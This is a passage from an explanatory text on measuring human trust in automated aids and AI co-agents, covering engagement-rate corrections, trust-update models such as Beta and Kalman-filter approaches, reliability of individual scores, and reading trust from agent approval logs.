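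In Wahn and Schmitz's experiments, paying for the bonus task made no significant difference to how often students handed over the tracking. Their choices may have depended on trust rather than money, but boredom would explain the result just as well. Each experiment had only 26 students, enough to detect a large difference between two experiments but not a moderate one.

Neither test can rule out an effect of experience. A higher reward leads people to choose the sums more often, so they have more chances to see the co-agent save their heat, and their trust may grow. Short trials with a co-agent that people already know would limit this effect.

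### From engagement rates to an estimate

The following invented results show the share of calms in which two groups of 30 people chose the sums, with the reward fixed. "First" and "third" mean the first and third trials of each kind, so all the choices come before the silent failures.

| | First trial | Third trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained co-agent group, without co-agent | 20% | 30% | +10 |
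| Trained co-agent group, with co-agent | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Learning co-agent group, without co-agent | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Learning co-agent group, with co-agent | 30% | 70% | +40 |

In the trials with a co-agent, engagement rose by 20 percentage points for the trained co-agent and 40 for the learning one. But it also rose by 10 points in the trials without a co-agent, where trust could not be the cause. Subtracting those 10 points leaves a rise of 10 points for the trained co-agent and 30 for the learning one.

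These figures are averages, and each person's choices are noisy because a trial contains only about 15 calms. If the corrected change has a standard deviation of 30 points between people, the 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 41 points for the learning co-agent and −1 to 21 points for the trained one. The experiment would then give good evidence that engagement with the learning co-agent grew for reasons connected with that co-agent, but only weak evidence of the same for the trained one.

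Subtracting percentages assumes that a rise from 20% to 30% means the same as a rise from 50% to 60%, which may not be true. An alternative is to compare odds. Without a co-agent, the odds of choosing the sums rose from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.7. If the odds had risen by the same factor between the first and third trials with a co-agent, the third-trial rates would have been 63% for the trained co-agent and 42% for the learning one. The actual rate was 70% in both cases, so the corrected changes are 7 and 28 points. The two methods give similar results here, but they could differ more if hardly anyone did the sums without a co-agent.

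Boredom could produce much of this pattern without any change in trust. If people's opinion of the trained co-agent stayed constant but they tired of counting and chose the sums more often, engagement with the co-agent might rise from 50% to 70%, as in the table. The cause would be clear from the trials without a co-agent, because engagement there would rise by a similar amount, perhaps from 20% to 40%, and the corrected change would be zero.

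Practice could do the same. People who get faster at arithmetic earn more from each calm, so the sums become more attractive in every kind of trial. People may also learn to count while they calculate, which would make the sums less risky. The hits in trials without a co-agent help to separate these possibilities. Bored people who choose the sums there will lose their heat about as often as before, while people who have learned to do both will lose it less often. They would also escape more of the silent failures.

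Some boredom might appear only when there is a co-agent to fall back on. A person who is sick of counting may keep counting when alone, because they would otherwise lose their heat, and stop as soon as the co-agent returns. The trials without a co-agent can't reveal this, but the group with the trained co-agent can. That group's co-agent was equally good in the first and third trials, so any boredom of this kind should raise the group's engagement too. Subtracting its corrected change from the other group's leaves 30 − 10 = 20 points, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 35.

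Those 20 points are a cautious estimate of how much engagement grew because the learning co-agent improved. They leave out any trust that people gained by getting to know a co-agent that was reliable from the start, because the subtraction removes it along with the effect of boredom. To measure that trust, researchers could add a third group with an ordinary timer that always vibrates three seconds before the wind, and tell them it can't fail. Boredom would raise this group's engagement too, but they would have little to learn about whether to trust the timer.

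The silent failures could still change the interpretation of the engagement rates. Suppose the wind hits people in 80% of the failures when they are doing sums and 40% when they have declined them, but in only 10% of the calms when they count without a co-agent. Many of those who declined the sums would then have been relying on the co-agent anyway. If they had begun to do so only in the later trials, the engagement rates would understate how much reliance had grown.

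## How can changes in trust be followed within a session and across sessions?

Comparing the first trial with the third shows whether people have become more willing to do the sums, but not when they changed or why. Someone might come to trust the co-agent gradually, or all at once after it saves a nearly full gauge. Experiments in which people rated their trust throughout a session show that trust doesn't simply rise and fall with the co-agent's performance.

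Psychologists at Dalhousie University ran two online experiments with an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. Participants saw a grid of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and judged which colour covered more of it. The true ratio was 51 to 49. The aid gave its answer first. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% over six blocks of 50 trials for 45 people, and rose from 50% to 100% for another 53. After every ten trials, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

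Trust fell in both groups, after a delay when the aid got worse and steadily when the aid got better. Trust did not recover even in the last block, when the improving aid was always right. In the second experiment, 49 new people used an aid that was right 70% of the time at first and always right from the fourth block onwards. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The psychologists conclude that automation should be about 70% reliable before people start to use it.

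The better start may not be the only reason for the difference. The second aid was also more accurate on average (90% against 75%) and was perfect for 150 trials instead of 50. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. For someone who is right 60% of the time alone, agreement would rise only from 50% with an aid that guesses to 60% with a perfect aid, which is hard to notice. For someone who is right 90% of the time, it would rise from 50% to 90%. This may be why the aid's reliability affected trust more when people were more self-confident. In the Frost Hollow, people feel the wind each time the co-agent misses it, so their trust might recover sooner.

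Participants' accuracy rose as the first aid improved, even though they reported less trust. Their accuracy would have risen even if they had followed the aid just as often as before. If someone follows it on half the trials and is otherwise right 60% of the time, their accuracy goes from 55% to 80% as the aid goes from guessing to perfect. A researcher who took better joint performance as a sign of growing trust would have wrongly concluded that trust rose.

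### Ratings at any time

A trust rating every ten trials can't show which event changed someone's mind. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) let 65 online participants rate their trust in a simulated robot arm at any time. Participants moved a slider below the video, and it stayed where they left it. They told the robot where to put coloured blocks in a space station. The robot placed four blocks in each of ten trials, using one of two algorithms: "Gamma", which placed every block correctly, or "Echo", which misplaced half of them.

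They moved it during 556 of 2,061 placements, or 27%. On average, they lowered it by 14.7 points with Echo and raised it by 16.3 points with Gamma. Dekarske and colleagues analysed the timing with a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment if it hasn't happened yet:

rating rate = baseline rate × exp(b₁ × success + b₂ × trust + b₃ × block placed)

The last variable is 0 until the robot puts the block down and 1 afterwards. For the first three blocks in a trial, b₃ was 1.97, so people became about seven times as likely to give a rating once the block was in place (e^1.97 ≈ 7). For the fourth block, it was about ten times. The level of trust made no difference to the timing, and the effect of success was no larger than its margin of error.

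People therefore gave ratings when they could see the result, most often after the fourth block, when they had no next placement to watch. The timing of a rating shows when someone had evidence and a free moment, which may be later than when their trust changed. The analysis also covers only placements with a rating. People who left the slider alone may have had no change in trust, or may have been too busy to report one.

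Researchers can summarise a series of ratings by the area under the trust curve. Dividing this area by the length of the session gives the average trust over time. The average doesn't show the direction of change, because a steady rise from 20 to 80 and a steady fall from 80 to 20 both average 50. When ratings are optional, the average also depends on how trust changed between them. Suppose a slider starts at 50 and the person moves it to 80 four minutes into a five-minute trial. If their trust jumped at that moment, the average is 56. If it had been climbing steadily from the start, the average is 68.

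### Updating trust after each success and failure

A model of how trust changes can fill the gaps between ratings. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and the predicted trust is its average:

trust = α / (α + β)

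Each success by the robot adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values and the two weights differ from person to person. For most people in the data that Guo and Yang used, failures had the larger weight. Suppose that someone starts with α = 60 and β = 40, and that w_s is 20 and w_f is 50:

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
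| Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 80 | 90 | 0.47 |
| Success | 100 | 90 | 0.53 |
| Success | 120 | 90 | 0.57 |

After the failure, it takes five successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.67. Later failures lower trust less, because the person has more experience by then. If α had reached 800 and β 400, trust would also be 0.67, but a failure would lower it only to 0.64.

If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

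r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With the weights in the example, this is 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It fell to 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

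The comparison may be unfair to the least accurate model, which normally also uses the person's behaviour, because Guo and Yang removed that part so that all three models used the same information. It would also be useful to compare the Beta model with the assumption that trust hasn't changed since the last rating. Most people's ratings settled after the early trials, so this assumption might also predict ratings well. The Beta model fitted some people poorly, including several whose ratings kept rising and falling.

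The model's main limitation for measuring trust is that it doesn't use any of the person's behaviour. If two people in the Frost Hollow have the same starting values and weights and experience the same gusts, the model predicts the same trust for both, even when one has stopped counting and the other hasn't. It can forecast how trust will respond to the co-agent's record, but only a new rating can correct the forecast.

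The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, as Guo and Yang acknowledge. If a co-agent misses the first five gusts, trust in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.17. It then takes 19 successes to return to 0.60, more than fit in a five-minute Frost Hollow trial. Trust recovers slowly because the model never reduces the weight of old failures. Multiplying α and β by 0.9 before each update would make older events gradually count for less, and trust would then recover after nine successes.

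Both versions predict that trust will rise when an aid is always right, whatever the weights. The Dalhousie participants who had started with the guessing aid showed no such rise, but this isn't a fair test, because the model assumes that people see each success and failure, and the Dalhousie participants didn't.

### Estimating hidden trust from behaviour

A state-space model uses the person's behaviour as well as the co-agent's record. It treats trust as a hidden quantity. One equation describes how trust changes, and others describe how it produces what researchers can observe. A team at the University of Michigan built such a model for drivers, using a simulated car and a letter search much like those in the experiment by Petersen and colleagues.

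The team put trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated that

trust after an event = 0.981 × trust before + effect of the event + random change

The effect was +3.36 for a correct alarm, −0.61 for a false alarm and −1.30 for a missed obstacle. If a driver's trust is 70, the model predicts 72.0 after a correct alarm, 68.1 after a false alarm and 67.4 after a miss. The other equations connect trust to three kinds of behaviour:

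share of time looking at the letters = 0.00687 × trust + noise

share of time using the automation = 0.00910 × trust + noise

search points per second = 0.00438 × trust + noise

A Kalman filter combines the prediction with the behaviour and gives more weight to whichever is more precise, as in the formula for combining a cue with one's own count. Suppose the prediction of 72 has a typical error of 2 points, and the driver then spends 55% of the time looking at the letters. On its own, this behaviour implies trust of about 80, with a typical error of 4.6 points. The filter gives the behaviour a weight of 2²/(2² + 4.6²) = 0.16, so the estimate rises from 72 to 73.3. The same calculation can run after every event with all three behaviours, without asking the driver anything.

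The team collected data from 80 drivers, each of whom did two trials with 12 events. They used data from 76 drivers to estimate the equations and data from the other four to test them. Over those four drivers' eight trials, the average error ranged from 2.7 to 20.7 points, with a mean of about 12.5, and it varied a good deal even between two trials by the same driver. In one trial, a driver reported less trust after a false alarm but then used the automation more, looked at the letters more and scored more points, so the estimate rose even though the driver's rating fell.

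The trust scores used for this test were partly assumed. After each event, drivers stopped the car and reported how their trust had changed, on a five-option scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. The team counted each step as three points and worked backwards from a questionnaire at the end of the trial. The largest change a driver could report was therefore six points, about half the average error of 12.5.

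The three behaviours also depend on one another, although the model treats them as separate evidence about trust. Drivers could search for letters only while the automation was on, and had to look at the letters to score. Someone who switched the automation off for any reason would do less of all three, and the filter would treat this as three independent signs of lower trust. The drivers also had less freedom than in a voluntary design, because the team expected them to search whenever the car was driving itself.

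A driver's habits also cause errors in the trust estimate. If the filter used only gaze, someone who looks at the letters ten percentage points less than average, perhaps because they always drive cautiously, would seem to have about 15 points less trust. The team allowed for such differences when they estimated the equations, but the filter starts with no information about a new driver's habits. The equations can also produce impossible values, since predicted trust would pass 100 and approach 176 after enough correct alarms.

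*Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* applies a Kalman filter to driving behaviour in different traffic events. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies set-based estimation to drivers in partly automated cars. This method produces a set of possible values instead of a single best guess.

A state-space model for the Frost Hollow could use occasional ratings and the choice before each calm:

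rating = trust + error

log-odds of choosing the sums = a + b × trust + c × reward + d × number of trials so far

The trials without a co-agent would help to estimate the effects of the reward and of growing boredom. The ratings are needed to tie the model's hidden quantity to trust. Without them, that quantity would be whatever makes the observed behaviours rise and fall together, which could be boredom as easily as trust.

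### From one session to the next

When people return for another session, they bring back their opinion of the co-agent and most of their skill at the game. Their tiredness has usually gone, and some of the novelty may have gone too. The following invented figures show how often a group chooses the sums in two sessions a week apart:

| | Session 1, first trial | Session 1, last trial | Session 2, first trial | Session 2, last trial |
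|---|---|---|---|---|
| With co-agent | 40% | 70% | 55% | 75% |
| Without co-agent | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Difference | 20 points | 35 points | 35 points | 40 points |

Between the sessions, engagement falls by 15 points both with the co-agent (from 70% to 55%) and without it. The difference between the two kinds of trial stays at 35 points, which suggests that people's trust carried over. The fall is more likely to have happened because people had grown tired of counting by the end of the first session and came back refreshed than because they lost trust during the week.

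Novelty is harder to remove this way because the co-agent itself can be new to people. They may hand over the timing in the first session just to see what happens. A practice session with the co-agent would let some of this curiosity wear off before measurement starts, but the measurements would then miss the period when trust first forms.

The co-agent may change between sessions as well. In the Frost Hollow, it started each trial with nothing learned, but the participant remembered how it had behaved in earlier trials. An experienced person might sensibly distrust such a co-agent for the first few gusts of every trial and trust it afterwards. Their average trust might stay the same for weeks while they became much better at judging when to rely on the co-agent. To see this, researchers would have to compare the person's trust at the same gusts across trials, such as the second and the tenth,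 as well as their average trust.

If the co-agent keeps what it has learned, or its developers update it, it starts each session with a different level of competence. People may also be unsure whether their earlier experience still applies. A clear name for each version might help, since Dekarske and colleagues found in earlier work that a name and a colour were enough for people to keep consistent opinions of different algorithms.

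Trust can change without contact with the co-agent. *TIP* (2023) extends Guo and Yang's model to teams in which people hear about a robot from each other. If a teammate trusts the robot more than the person does, the person's α rises by an amount that depends on the gap and on how much the person trusts the teammate. Participants who discuss an experiment between sessions could influence each other in the same way, so it is worth asking them about the co-agent at the start of each session as well as the end.

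### Separating people from changes within them

Data from several sessions contain differences between people as well as changes within each person. A mixed model, which is a regression that allows each person their own baseline, can separate them by splitting the trust rating into two parts:

use = baseline + b_within × (rating − person's average rating) + b_between × person's average rating + c × trial number + person's own offset + error

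In the earlier example of two invented people, each person used the co-agent more as their own trust rose, but the more trusting person used it less overall. The slope within each person is +10 percentage points of use per point of trust, but the slope between them is −3.3, because the more trusting person's average trust rating is three points higher and their average use is ten percentage points lower.

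When a study has several sessions, a researcher can split each trust rating into three parts. Suppose someone's average rating is 5 in the first session and 7 in the second, so their overall average is 6. A rating of 8 in the second session consists of their overall average of 6, one point because trust was higher in that session, and one point because it was higher still in that trial. The researcher can then test whether behaviour changes with trust from session to session, from trial to trial, or both.

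In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computing students, watched seven short videos, each with a question and an answer attributed to an AI. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar video, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully.

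When someone's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). This relation is far stronger than the weak correlations Patton found across people. The method may have produced part of it, because people rated their trust immediately before choosing and could easily make the two answers consistent. The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by delegating to an AI that was wrong.

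Delegation also rose during the session for reasons other than rated trust. With trust held constant, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by 22% with each task, making them about 3.3 times as high at the seventh task as at the first. Rated trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues treat the rise in delegation as an exploratory finding and can't tell whether people were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired. It still shows why the model needs a term for the trial number. A researcher who had only the delegation choices might have reported that trust grew over the seven tasks.

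The model removes stable differences between people, but it can't remove other influences that change along with trust. If a person's self-confidence falls whenever their trust rises, b_within will include the effects of both.

### Clear on average, unclear for individuals

A measure may show that a group's trust rose without showing whose trust rose most. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that experimenters want everyone to respond alike to a task, so that the average effect is clear, while researchers who study individual differences need people to respond differently. When everyone responds alike, the measured differences between people are mostly noise.

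The usual measure of how consistently a task distinguishes people is the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Suppose that a co-agent raises engagement in the sums by 20 percentage points on average. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, each measurement of a person's effect has a standard error of 10 points, and the sessions don't differ on average. With 60 people, the average effect has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it would be easy to detect. But the reliability of individual scores is only 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so a person with one of the highest scores in the first session could easily be below average in the second.

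Hedge and colleagues tested seven well-known psychological tasks, each in two sessions about three weeks apart. In one of them, the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word and are slower when the word names a different colour. This slowing had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. In a task with large letters made of small ones, people responded faster to the large letters. That effect was robust on average, but its reliability was zero. A questionnaire about impulsive behaviour had reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91.

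Subtracting one condition from another often makes the problem worse. In a task in which people respond to an arrow and ignore the arrows around it, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 in the two main conditions, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. If two scores have equal variance and equal reliability, the reliability of their difference is

(reliability of each score − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

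If engagement with and without a co-agent each had a reliability of 0.8, and the two correlated at 0.7, their difference would have a reliability of 0.33. Researchers need to subtract one from the other to remove the effects of boredom and practice from the average, but the difference is a poor basis for ranking people by trust. Its low reliability also weakens any correlation with a questionnaire. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.6 × √(0.33 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33.

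Changes in one person's trust are also difficult to follow across sessions. If someone makes 45 choices with a co-agent and 45 without one in each of two sessions, and chooses the sums about half the time, the difference between their rates of choosing the sums with and without the co-agent can be compared across sessions. The change in that difference has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so it would have to exceed about 29 points to be distinguishable from chance.

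Reliability between sessions may also be low because people's trust has changed, as it is expected to. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* distinguishes consistency across sessions from consistency between two halves of the same session. If people's scores on odd- and even-numbered calms agree closely but their scores in two sessions don't, something about them has probably changed. If their scores on odd- and even-numbered calms also disagree, the measure is too noisy to show a change.

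In five experiments, *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* found that modified versions of standard tasks gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. Rewards could be calibrated in a similar way, by choosing sums that some people accept and others decline, because offers that nearly everybody accepts reveal little about anyone.

### Planned errors and records of delegation

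Two proposals from 2026, neither yet carried out, would follow trust for longer. Janaka and colleagues want evaluations of smart glasses to cover at least three sessions and include deliberate system errors. In their example, people walk along a corridor with obstacles on three consecutive days while the glasses decide when to show them messages. In the second session, the glasses show a message at a bad moment, just as the person meets an obstacle. The researchers would record how often the person overrides the system and collect a short trust rating after each session.

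In the invented results, overrides rise from 5% to 21% after the error and fall to 9% by the end of the third session. Janaka and colleagues regard this recovery as the main evidence about trust. A planned error is useful because everyone experiences the same failure at a known time. But overrides could also fall by the third session because people were tired of correcting the glasses or had stopped paying attention. A comparison group that never experienced the error would show how much overrides change anyway. Each rate would also need to come from many messages. With only 40, one person's 9% would mean three or four overrides and 5% would mean two, which is too small a difference to show whether that person had fully recovered.

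Chiatti and colleagues propose recording delegation while people work, instead of asking what they would do next time. Each record would include how much of the task the person handed over, how they checked the AI's work, and whether they took back control after a problem. The researchers would also vary the time pressure, the stakes and how competent the AI seems. They would ask about trust occasionally, such as before the task, at fixed checkpoints and after planned failures, rather than after every decision. The answers could show whether trust changed when delegation did.

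Software that runs AI agents can already log some of this behaviour. A coding agent, for instance, may ask the user to approve each action or have permission to continue until the user interrupts it. The logs can cover months of real work, far more than any laboratory study. However, more automatic approval and fewer interruptions do not necessarily mean more trust.

People can interrupt an agent more often as they give it more freedom, because the way they supervise it has changed. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which the log records as a refusal. Once they let the agent continue by itself, they have to interrupt it to stop the same action.

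Comparing experienced users with new ones can make trust appear to grow with experience, because people who distrust an agent are more likely to stop using it. Suppose that 50 new users approve actions automatically in 10% of their sessions and another 50 do so in 50%, for an average of 30%. If 40 people in the first group stop using the agent, the average among those who remain is 43%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time avoids this error, but their behaviour may also change because their tasks become easier or harder, or because the developers replace the agent with a better one. To measure trust from the logs, researchers would need to record the agent's version and the kind of task, and ask some users to rate their trust from time to time.
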